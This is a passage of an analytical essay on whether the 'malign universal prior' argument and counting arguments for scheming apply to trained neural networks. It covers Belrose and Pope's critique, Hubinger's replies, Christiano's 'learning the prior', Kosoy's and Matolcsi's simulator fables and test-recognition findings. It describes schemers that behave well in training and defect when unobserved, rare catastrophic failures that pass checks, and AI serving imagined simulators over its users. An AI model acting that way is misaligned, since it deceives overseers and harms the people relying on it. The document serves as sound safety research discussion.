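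A network's initial random weights are very unlikely to contain a simulator already. If 1,000 bits have to be right and the network has $10^{12}$ places where they could occur, the chance is around $2^{-960}$.

Long simulations are also difficult for gradient descent. To adjust the starting state, it must trace how a small change in that state affects the eventual output. If each tick enlarges the effect by a tenth, the effect grows by a factor of about $10^{41}$ over 1,000 ticks, and the gradient is far too large and erratic to follow. If each tick shrinks the effect by a tenth, about $10^{-46}$ of it remains, and the gradient is too small to register.

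None of this proves which networks gradient descent can reach, but there is experimental evidence that ordinary training misses some networks close to its path. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on one set of examples and badly on a second. The networks were nearly perfect on the first set but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Many of them had weights close to those of networks trained in the ordinary way, which scored 98.5 per cent on new examples.

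The experiment concerns bad generalization, a much less exotic failure than a simulated world. Goldstein and colleagues needed an explicit reward to reach the poisoned networks. There is no such reward for reaching a simulator, and unlike those networks, a simulator isn't known to lie near any path that training takes.

### The case against carrying the argument over

Belrose and Pope reject extending the argument from the universal prior to real networks. They suggest that Christiano's speculation about Solomonoff's method inspired the current literature on scheming, but they write, "Neural nets look nothing like this." They consider a region of the brain a better comparison, because the part of the cortex that handles language doesn't pretend to model language while pursuing some hidden objective.

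They direct most of their essay at what Carlsmith calls the counting argument. The argument is that an honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well for strategic reasons. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest models, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this strict version. He prefers a hazier one, which gives scheming substantial weight because there are many ways to become a schemer, unless there is some reason training would avoid them.

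Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Their example, an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are $10^8$ possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples perfectly is

$$19{,}999^{\,10^8 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other pair. By the logic of counting, the network should have memorized the examples and failed on everything else. It learned to add. The same logic predicts that wider networks, which can represent more functions, should generalize worse, but with suitable settings they usually generalize better and never worse.

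Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favor one. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way, but treating every resting angle as equally likely would predict that dice often balance on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

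Other skeptics accept more of the original argument. Charlie Steiner's August 2022 post is titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* The forum index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists it among the variations on Christiano's argument. In the 2024 discussion of nostalgebraist's objection, one commenter thought the argument wasn't so much wrong as based on a confused hypothetical. In this commenter's view, its implications depend on how someone gets access to an uncomputable prior, what kind of approximation they use, and whether others would care about influencing them.

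Another commenter in that discussion defended the argument but considered it irrelevant to real AI. In this view, the argument applies only to a system with a naive module that works out which universe it is probably in and acts on the answer without considering whether someone has manipulated it. A designer might build such a module by hand, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning would probably use its other abilities to reason about its situation, and could discount suspicious hypotheses as people do.

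A reply to this comment defended the argument as an extreme case of a common problem, in which a badly specified prior leads to unintended behavior. For instance, a game-playing program might learn to overvalue a useful resource such as money, and so search only strategies that accumulate it. The program would then seem to want money for its own sake, even if its stated goal was correct and did not mention money. This defense makes the malign prior a useful warning about priors in general, but it gives no reason to think that a network contains anything like Christiano's agents.

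### Hubinger's replies

Hubinger never claimed that the universal prior simply carries over to trained networks. In a 2019 footnote to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, he warned that his example of a simplicity preference selecting a deceptive program "does not straightforwardly generalize to actual machine learning systems". In the 2024 discussion, he agreed that Solomonoff's method is obviously wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning. He said he had brought it up to show where the parody's mathematics went wrong.

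His objection was that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the programs or circuits that compute them. Another commenter gave an example with files of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Suppose a lookup table of the training data takes up half the file. The other 4 million bits can be anything, so $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ files contain the table. A general rule that takes up one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ files contain the rule. The general rule therefore appears in $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as many files as the lookup table. The same padding argument produces the weights in the universal prior.

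The parody therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not arguments that count other things. Networks appear to favor functions with short descriptions, since many more weight settings produce them.

Counting programs can also revive the case for scheming. Suppose the intended goal takes 500 bits to specify, and a schemer needs 300 extra bits of machinery for long-term planning but would behave well in training with any goal. A schemer's 500 goal bits can then be filled in $2^{500}$ ways, while an honest program's can be filled in only one. The extra machinery reduces the schemers' advantage by a factor of $2^{300}$, which leaves them ahead by $2^{200}$. If the machinery took 700 bits, honest programs would be ahead by the same factor. The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows, as it did in the earlier comparisons of speed and simplicity.

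The argument also assumes that a network stores its goal in a separate place, and that the rest of the network will pursue whatever goal is stored there. Belrose and Pope instead think a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that its "goal" is a summary people give of the resulting behavior. A general-purpose planner would have to keep information that is useless for its actual task, so training does little to favor one.

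They also don't think an explicit inner objective would settle the matter. They imagine a hospital system that generates many treatment plans, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. More searching would lead it to plans that exploit flaws in the estimator, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to blackmailing the hospital into canceling surgery. The example is convincing for an estimator trained on past medical plans, but less so for a system that has learned to plan over long periods and knows that people are training it.

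Someone asked the commenters who defended counting what it adds if simplicity already determines the weights. The example was a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly every possible guess about the bias is wrong, but the data still leave little doubt that it is close to 0.6. The defenders answered that one should count the possibilities, weighting each by its probability, and that under every reasonable weighting most of the total falls on goals people would not want. The questioner thought this proved too much. Assistants trained on English instructions can follow instructions in other languages, which would seem impossible if training never gave developers what they want.

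Hubinger wanted the most realistic prior that theorists can still reason about, such as a preference for small circuits or fast programs. Belrose replied that these are also poor models of gradient descent, and that a better one already exists. As a randomly initialized network becomes infinitely wide, the functions it computes follow a known distribution, the neural network Gaussian process. A related tool, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training changes the function. Hubinger called this exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but said it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. Belrose had not seen a counting argument based on those properties and asked for one.

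The underlying disagreement was philosophical. Hubinger wanted to count algorithms, but Belrose doubted that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements, beyond its weights and the function they compute. If there is no such fact, we can't learn anything about networks by counting programs or circuits until someone explains how to match them to networks.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on the alternative of counting settings of the actual weights. Hubinger accepted this in principle but thought researchers did not understand the space of weights well enough to do it. A critic who otherwise sided with Belrose and Pope held much the same position. Carlsmith had likewise complained that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what simplicity means and how training is supposed to select for it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, restates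 the inference with the proviso that we should expect the more numerous kind unless we have a strong reason to expect the other. The two sides still disagree about whether gradient descent provides such a reason.

### Deception without a simulated world

Trained networks do not contain evolved civilizations that send forecasts to the networks' users. Networks perform far too few operations to simulate one, which alone makes this about as certain as anything in the subject, and gradient descent would be very unlikely to produce such a world even with far more computation. But one commenter pointed out that worries about scheming are older than Christiano's posts and that arguments about machine learning never involved life evolving inside a simulation, so the absence of simulated civilizations does not affect those arguments.

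A network can perform well in training and then behave badly elsewhere without any extra computation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and it still went right when the coin was somewhere else. This is deceptive only in the looser sense, since the agent had no strategy for passing its training.

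Putting the coin in random positions in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although many strange policies would also have fitted those episodes. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that networks tend to generalize sensibly. But the fix depended on knowing which feature of the game to vary. Developers who don't know how the conditions of use will differ from training cannot add the right examples.

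Belrose and Pope think it is enough for a system to behave well in every situation it is likely to encounter, and that evolution faced the same manageable problem. A commenter replied that birth rates had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. This is the mismatch between human drives and fitness that Dai had pointed to.

Deception in the stricter sense also requires a lasting goal, an understanding of training, and the ability to plan around it. Unlike the parts of a simulated world, each of these could develop because it is useful. Knowing how people deceive one another and how companies train AI systems helps a model predict text, and planning helps it do well when trained on long tasks. One commenter noted that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get through a selection process, and that goal-directed reasoning is an obvious thing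 for systems to learn if developers train them directly to achieve outcomes. Another thought such deception was unlikely in a model trained only to predict, and worried mainly about what comes after pretraining. This distinction between prediction and later training answers the comparison with the language cortex, which is much more like a pure predictor than an agent.

Belrose and Pope give two reasons why training should still avoid the result. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior completely when it sees subtle signs that this is safe. The first reason is much weaker when a model can write its reasoning down. The second is better, but it applies mostly to a schemer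 that needs subtle signs, and a model that suddenly receives control of real machinery has a very obvious one.

The defenders' argument requires a system that already has the relevant abilities. One defender conceded that counting arguments provide negligible evidence about systems that cannot deceive strategically, and that most randomly chosen policies are poor deceivers. He argued that anyone discussing a very capable AI has already assumed that training produced the needed abilities, so only the AI's goal remains in question. He also granted that speed favors honesty, though he thought the effect might be infinitesimal. In a network with spare capacity, the cap gives no reason to think the effect is larger.

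A limit on computation also doesn't rule out a version of the original argument in which nobody simulates the aliens. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers the hypothesis that Earth is an exhibit in an alien zoo, whose keepers may interfere with what a predictor sees. According to the post, a speed prior probably wouldn't exclude this hypothesis, because a program can estimate how likely Earth is to be in a zoo without representing the universe around it. This estimate might fit easily within a network's $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per token, as might the statistical estimates that Kosoy described in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

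## Routes that need no simulated universe

A network can easily contain a learning procedure, and perhaps reasoning about civilizations, even though it is too small to simulate a civilization. In 2020 Christiano argued that if a predictor starts from a poor prior, a learner inside it that reasons from a better one can take over its predictions. Kosoy worries about a predictor that is capable enough to reason about whether somebody is simulating it.

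### A learner with a better prior

A universal prior can be wasteful, but it can never be hopelessly wrong. For any computable prior *Q*, a universal prior *P* satisfies

$$P(x) > c\,Q(x)$$

for every string *x*, where *c* is a constant above zero that does not depend on *x*. The inequality holds because *P* includes *Q* among its own candidates, at a fixed price in bits. So *P* can arrive at a good forecast through a program that describes the world, or through a program that describes a learner, which then works out the world from the data.

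Christiano expects the learner to win on realistic data, because drawing a program at random is not a very good prior, even in a sensible programming language. Someone who knew nothing about the world could improve on it just by thinking. They know that they exist and have decisions to make, so they can drop every hypothesis in which nobody observes anything or no decision matters. This eliminates the great majority of programs and leaves more probability for the real world. A program that contains a general reasoner gets the same benefit, and the only added complexity is the description of the reasoner.

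Suppose the learner adds 1,000 bits to the length of a program but saves 0.01 bit per observation by giving each actual event about 0.7 per cent more probability than the rest of the mixture does. After 100,000 observations, the savings offset the added length. After another 1,000, they exceed it by 10 bits, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in the program's favour.

The saving cannot continue forever, because the rest of the mixture is learning too. Let *K* be the number of bits that the right description of the world costs in the outer prior, *k* the number it costs in the learner's own prior, and *d* the cost of describing the learner. Once both have found the right description they predict alike, and the learner has gained *K* − *k* bits in total. It finishes ahead only if

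$$K - k > d.$$

If *K* is 6,000 and *k* and *d* are both 1,000, the saving runs out after 500,000 observations, with the learner 4,000 bits ahead. If *K* is 1,800, the saving runs out after 80,000 observations, and the learner stays 200 bits behind. The learner's prior therefore has to be better by more bits than it takes to specify the learner, and nobody has estimated these quantities for a real prediction problem.

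Christiano thinks the same thing could happen in neural networks, whose implicit prior he considers strange. In *Learning the prior* (2020), he notes that training may produce the model with the smallest weights, the one gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that works best when units are switched off at random. None of these is close to what a sensible person would believe after seeing the data, so networks need more data than they should.

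This version of the argument avoids both obstacles to the simulated world. A learner can run within a network's limit on computation, since transformers already learn from examples in their input. Gradient descent can build the learner in stages, because even a crude one improves predictions a little. Over a trillion training tokens, an improvement of 0.01 bit per token adds up to 10 billion bits. But none of this shows that the learner would be a reasoner with its own aims.

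### Why the learner might want something else

Christiano worries about a part of a network that predicts better than the rest because he expects the simplest good learners to be goal-directed, meaning that they predict well because they are trying to. Like the general reasoner that might fit under a cap on running time, such a learner could have almost any lasting goal and still predict well until people could no longer check its answers.

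The claim that the simplest good learners have goals is a guess. A learner with goals might also never think of misusing its forecasts. Its outputs have only affected the computation around it. A simple model in which they have no other effects explains its whole past, so a learner that favors simple models might not expect its forecasts to change anything outside that computation. This seems fairly reassuring for a learner whose data is only columns of numbers, but much less so for one whose data includes text about AI systems and the people who use them.

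Christiano's other concern depends on a distinction between accessible and inaccessible information, and it applies even if the learner hides nothing. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check would also report that information correctly. What Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it. Her thoughts may be inaccessible. A model that predicts her words may represent her thoughts in detail, but it needs extra machinery to put them into words, and nobody can check the result. Similarly, a person can check what a bank statement says more easily than how much money they really have.

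Training a model to answer such questions anyway may produce a forerunner of the human imitator, a policy that predicts which answer would most please the trainer. This is accessible information, because training provides evidence about what pleases them.

The distinction matters because people care about inaccessible things, such as whether a plan leaves them safe and free, while an agent with a simpler goal may not need to know them. Christiano's example of such a goal is total reward over the next 50 years, which a model might learn to predict by extending what it knows about the next 50 minutes. Human interests can prosper only if one particular quantity is accessible, whereas an agent with other aims can become dangerous as long as some ambitious goal is accessible. To show the harm of ignoring inaccessible facts, he imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option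 improves an easily measured number. It would let its code decay, alienate its customers and use up everything else that it couldn't measure.

Christiano fears that a bad prior handicaps AI systems more when they have to answer the hard questions, and that only the systems people want have to answer them. If it handicapped every system equally, it would be only an inconvenience. He considers the unequal handicap a huge obstacle in theory and thinks there is a reasonable chance that it matters in practice.

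### Learning the prior

His remedy is to give the outer system a prior good enough that no inner learner can beat it. *Learning the prior* describes how to get such a prior from people. Let *D* be a set of past questions with known answers, and *D\** a set of questions about the coming years. If *D* is small, a person can study it and forecast the answers to *D\**. If *D\** is too large to answer in full, the person can answer a random sample, and a network trained on those answers can predict how the person would answer the rest. The network never has to extrapolate from past questions to future ones, because the person has already done so.

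When *D* is too large for anyone to read, the method uses a text *Z*, a few pages of background assumptions, trends and estimates. People judge how plausible *Z* is on its face, which gives Prior(*Z*). They also forecast individual answers on the assumption that *Z* is true, and a network *f* learns to imitate these forecasts. The search then looks for the text that maximizes

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z).$$

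This is Bayes' rule with human judgments of plausibility in place of program lengths. Suppose people find one text a billion times less plausible than another, which puts it 30 bits behind, but it assigns each of 10,000 past answers a log-probability 0.01 bits higher on average. It gains 100 bits and ends up 70 bits ahead. Now suppose a text agrees with its rival about the whole past but adds that simulators will interfere next year. If people also find this text a billion times less plausible, it starts 30 bits behind and, as with *Switch* against *Ones*, the past answers cannot close the gap.

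The method as described produces only rather poor, human-level forecasts, because nobody has practiced on the data. Christiano therefore wants *Z* to be something like a library too large for any person to read. Two models could debate what the library implies about a question, quoting short passages to a human judge. Or a person could break the question into smaller ones and pass them to copies of the model, a method called amplification. Nobody could write the library out, so another network would have to stand in for it. Christiano says this is far from a convincing case that the method would work, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

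In the discussion of his proposal, Christiano became less hopeful about compressing the library. To compete with an ordinary network, *Z* would have to capture what that network learned from the data, so it might end up looking much like the network's weights. People would then have to understand those weights well enough to reason with them. He said this seemed really hard and might only restate the original problem.

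A reader named Chantiel raised a more basic objection. The procedure uses ordinary networks to learn the better prior, and those networks start from the prior people worry about. An agent able to influence a network's beliefs would also want to influence the prior that the network produces. It could make that prior behave well until an important moment and look as safe as possible to anyone inspecting it. The only defenses Chantiel could see were a learner too stupid to do this or very good tools for inspecting what it has learned.

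The random sampling partly addresses the problem, because the networks only face questions drawn from the same pool as their training questions. But a network can still misbehave at random. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described a policy that gives a catastrophic answer so rarely that it will probably get through training. For example, suppose people check 10,000 answers and the network then gives 100,000 more. A policy that gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of passing the check, and then a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one catastrophic answer afterwards. Christiano agreed that sampling guarantees only good average quality. He considered rare failures a separate problem, which developers could tackle by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. He added that without human forecasts, they wouldn't know which answers counted as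 misbehavior.

Shah, who summarized the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, made a similar point about motives. This training rewards a system for extending its beliefs as people would, but the system might do so only to gain power. A way to prevent that might also address unsafe priors, and developers would then not need to teach the network a human prior.

### A predictor that suspects it is in a simulation

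Kosoy illustrates her argument with a fable. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. It arrives with no memories, a command of language and a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the physics of the wizards' world, but is still troubled by why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea.

To answer this, the Holy One turns to "metacosmology", Kosoy's name for the statistical study of simple universes and their inhabitants. She thinks a speed prior would still allow such study. The Holy One finds that many civilizations would want to simulate a world like its own, from its point of view, so that it would believe it was in a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains why the observer is the Holy One, though it explains nothing about the physics of the wizards' world. The Holy One concludes that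 the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them. In another ending, it expects them to change the world soon and forecasts accordingly.

Kosoy concludes from this that the details of Solomonoff's method hardly matter. In her view, the argument applies to any AI that meets the conditions she set for speed priors: it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions (she calls such hypotheses "cartesian"), and it can reason well enough to do metacosmology.

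A cartesian hypothesis has to describe a world and include a bridge rule, which identifies the events in that world that are the AI's observations. The number of bits this rule needs changed Wyeth's mind about the universal prior. Simulators who care about the AI can keep that number low by putting its observations somewhere easy to specify. Suppose the true hypothesis needs 300 bits for its bridge rule, while the simulation hypothesis needs 220 bits for its bridge rule and everything else that the true hypothesis lacks. The simulation hypothesis then leads by 80 bits, or about $10^{24}$ to 1, even though nothing the AI has seen looks suspicious.

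Kosoy claims that neural networks are vulnerable, as speed priors are, because any powerful AI needs to prefer simple explanations. Of her three conditions, the one about the AI's own observations is the hardest to establish for a network. Language models learn to predict documents, and nobody has shown that they weigh explicit hypotheses about which events in a universe are their inputs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that programmers would control such hypotheses, called bridge rules. He said that if people have bridge rules at all, these emerge as learning procedures interact with experience, and the genome does not fix them in advance. Kosoy replied that programmers do control what an AI can believe, because they write specific code that works better for some hypotheses than others.

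Her preferred remedy is to remove the bridge rules, and she has worked on a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the world without reference to an observer. Christiano accepted that this would take away one advantage of the simulation hypothesis, but thought the simulators would keep the other, which comes from concentrating on important decisions. He suggested that an AI should choose actions by their effect on what it values, and use predictions only to help it do so. A simulation might then dominate the AI's forecasts of its own experience without dominating its decisions.

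The two also disagreed about caution. An AI could consult several hypotheses and stop to ask a person whenever they disagree. Kosoy noted that if the AI stopped for every disagreement, it would never do anything, so it has to ignore hypotheses below some weight. Christiano put the limit at about 30 bits. In the example above, the true hypothesis is 80 bits behind, so the AI would ignore it.

Kosoy also challenged the idea that belief in simulators is always a mistake. Suppose metacosmology explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, as the value that simulators tend to choose. She asked Christiano whether it would then be rational to predict the world by reasoning about simulators. No such evidence exists, but if it did, people would have the same reason as the AI to take simulators seriously, and they could accept its conclusion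 as a discovery.

### Asking for the wrong number

Matolcsi tells a simpler story with no bridge rules and no universal prior. Humanity must choose between fighting an alien civilization and giving in to its territorial demands. It asks an honest superintelligent oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years later. Ordinary evidence suggests that humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle in such a crisis takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated crises for every real one. It also judges that the aliens' values are more common among likely simulators than human values are. It therefore expects the simulators to reward concessions and predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

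These invented numbers show what goes wrong.

| | Real crisis | Simulated crises |
|---|---|---|
| How many | 1 | 1 million |
| Chance of approval after war | 90% | 0% |
| Chance of approval after concessions | 20% | 100% |
| Resources that depend on each decision | $10^{12}$ | 1 |

When the oracle counts each crisis equally, it gives war less than a one-in-a-million chance of approval and concessions a chance of more than 99.9999 per cent. If it weights each crisis by the resources at stake, the real one counts a million times as much as all the simulated ones together, and the chances become about 90 per cent for war and 20 per cent for concessions. The humans needed the weighted figures, but the question they asked called for the unweighted ones.

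Matolcsi also points out that a farmer whose planet is about to change hands has a good argument against being in a simulation, since nobody would bother to simulate a farmer in detail just to influence oracles. The argument is weaker for the oracle, which has heard only one sentence from the farmer and can doubt that the farmer exists. Even an oracle that believed everyone on Earth existed would remain exploitable, because simulating the whole planet would still take few resources compared with those that depend on the real decision.

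Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to his own life. He thinks he was probably in a short simulation while writing about simulations, and that it would probably end soon afterwards. But he would refuse a $100 bet that he will see a farewell message in the sky, because the money would be worth almost nothing if he won. He recommends acting more or less as if this were the real world.

The universal prior is one way to fill in the details of this story when the universe is infinite and counting simulations makes no sense. Matolcsi thinks most of the debate about tiny Turing machines is a distraction because the simulators could live in a universe like ours.

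Several readers doubted that an oracle could learn what simulators want. Almost any goal gives someone a reason to acquire computing power, so knowing that someone is running a simulation hardly narrows down their values. Without a guess about those values, the oracle has no reason to favor concessions over war. Matolcsi replied that some actions would please nearly all simulators, such as handing control to an AI whose job is to work out what simulators want and do it. He also expected a superintelligence to learn at least something about their values. A little information is enough for the simple calculation in his story, but it might not be enough if there were rival simulators with opposite aims.

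Someone else compared the oracle to a person who gives in whenever a stranger threatens to torture vast numbers of people in another universe. They argued that anyone could exploit an AI that took such threats seriously, for instance to make it print racial slurs. So companies would train this behavior out of their products long before they built a superintelligence. Another reader added that reinforcement learning produces habits that earn reward in training, and devotion to a hypothetical god would not earn any. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce an oracle like his. He calls the story mostly a thought experiment and expects more ordinary problems with oracles to matter first.

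### Imitating a predictor that others can manipulate

*Malign Prior Arguments* also lists a variation by Cleo Nardo, who asks whether the problem could arise in language models running on ordinary hardware. In Nardo's example, Alice finds a box with a red button and asks a model whether it makes ice cream. Pressing the button would actually release a swarm of gremlins.

The model might simply estimate how likely it is that such a box makes ice cream. But it might instead have learned to predict what an ideal machine that simulated every possible world would conclude. Some of those worlds contain gremlins who know about Alice and send working ice-cream makers to simulated copies of her, so that the machine's answer will encourage the real Alice to press the button. A model that had learned Christiano's argument could infer this without simulating anything, and it would then raise its own estimate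 because the manipulated machine's estimate would be higher.

How much it would raise the estimate depends on how insecure the imagined machine is. If the gremlins can affect only their own world, the change is tiny, because a gremlin world whose program is *L* bits long has a weight of only about $2^{-L}$. If they can break out of their simulation and alter the machine's software, they can set the answer to 99 per cent, and a model that imagined such a machine would also give 99 per cent.

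Nardo suggests that training may fit "predict the world" and "predict what a simulator would say about the world" equally well. The two give the same answers when nobody has manipulated the simulator, so most training examples fit both. But predicting the simulator takes extra reasoning, which helps only with text about simulators. The model would also have to predict that manipulation succeeds, which is the point in dispute. In ordinary use, answering the question about the simulator would be an odd misreading of what the user meant.

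### Would a sensible reasoner fall for it?

Byrnes thought the Holy One didn't reason much like a person. People learn what is good from many labeled examples, and a Holy One that learned this way would come to value helping the chief wizard, helping its summoner and repairing the world. Normally a single plan serves all three. If metacosmology suggested that the summoner was someone else, the Holy One would feel torn, and people in that position tend to favor what is concrete and familiar. Byrnes was confident that no argument about the structure of the multiverse would persuade him to stab his family.

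Kosoy asked Byrnes to suppose he was highly confident that simulators would send his family to hell unless he did it, and to heaven if he did. Surgeons cut people open for their own good, and some people have done terrible things because they believed a god required it. Byrnes answered that he couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind, because he would always doubt whether he should be thinking that way. Kosoy attributed this doubt to nobody yet knowing any metacosmology.

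He then asked Kosoy why an AI should believe the simulators' story if she, also a capable general reasoner, would not. She answered that the argument's force depends on who is considering it. It is persuasive for the Holy One, whose decisions matter enormously, and much less so for a milkmaid, whom no simulator would bother to target. So even if people are right to dismiss the argument for themselves, it doesn't follow that an AI in charge of important decisions would dismiss it.

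This answer is good, but it doesn't establish that a trained system would follow the argument to its conclusion. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a commenter who had argued that idealized agents face the danger conceded that real ones would probably escape it. The commenter expected the first superintelligent systems to rely on rough common sense, as people do. Before adopting any formal theory of how to reason, they would examine puzzles like this one far more thoroughly than people have. This prediction assumes that developers won't force a fixed prior on a system before it has had time to examine those puzzles.

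Another participant thought that a good decision theory could protect even a formal reasoner, which might resolve never to reward anyone for simulating it. The reply was that, to the reasoner, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about how the world is, and a reasoner needs some beliefs before it can apply any decision theory.

Experience could correct such a belief if the simulators' promises failed to come true. Wyeth observed that belief in a threat can last longer, because an AI that always obeys never finds out what would have happened if it had refused. Even with promises, the correction may come too late if the AI has to do something irreversible, such as handing over control, before the reward is due.

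Byrnes concluded from the exchange that he would try to build a system that finds it unpleasant to rethink its whole picture of reality in response to arguments about observers, and that stops to ask for guidance when its motives conflict. He thought this might be enough for a moderately superhuman system, but perhaps not for a much stronger one. Kosoy's objection about constant stopping also applies here.

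### What models have done so far

The closest thing to this behavior in real systems is test recognition. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning, before they answer, that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, reported rates of such remarks between 2 and 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. Such a remark does not prove that the suspicion changed what the model did next, and a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

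The resemblance to Kosoy's fable is loose. In both cases a system infers that someone has staged its situation, and it may have a reason to act differently. But testers exist, the training text describes them, and a model that infers it is being tested is often right. It can base that inference on details such as an implausible company name or a conveniently placed password, and training may even reward it for guessing what the testers want. The Holy One has no such evidence. It relies on an argument about which universes are simple, and it has never been rewarded for believing in simulators.

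Kosoy, Matolcsi and Nardo give no example of a model that changed a forecast because it believed that beings outside our universe were simulating it. To look for one, researchers would need to give a model pairs of questions that differ only in how much depends on the answer. A model that expected simulators to interfere at important moments would give different forecasts within a pair. A model that expected testers to interfere would do the same, and only its reasoning could show which it expected.
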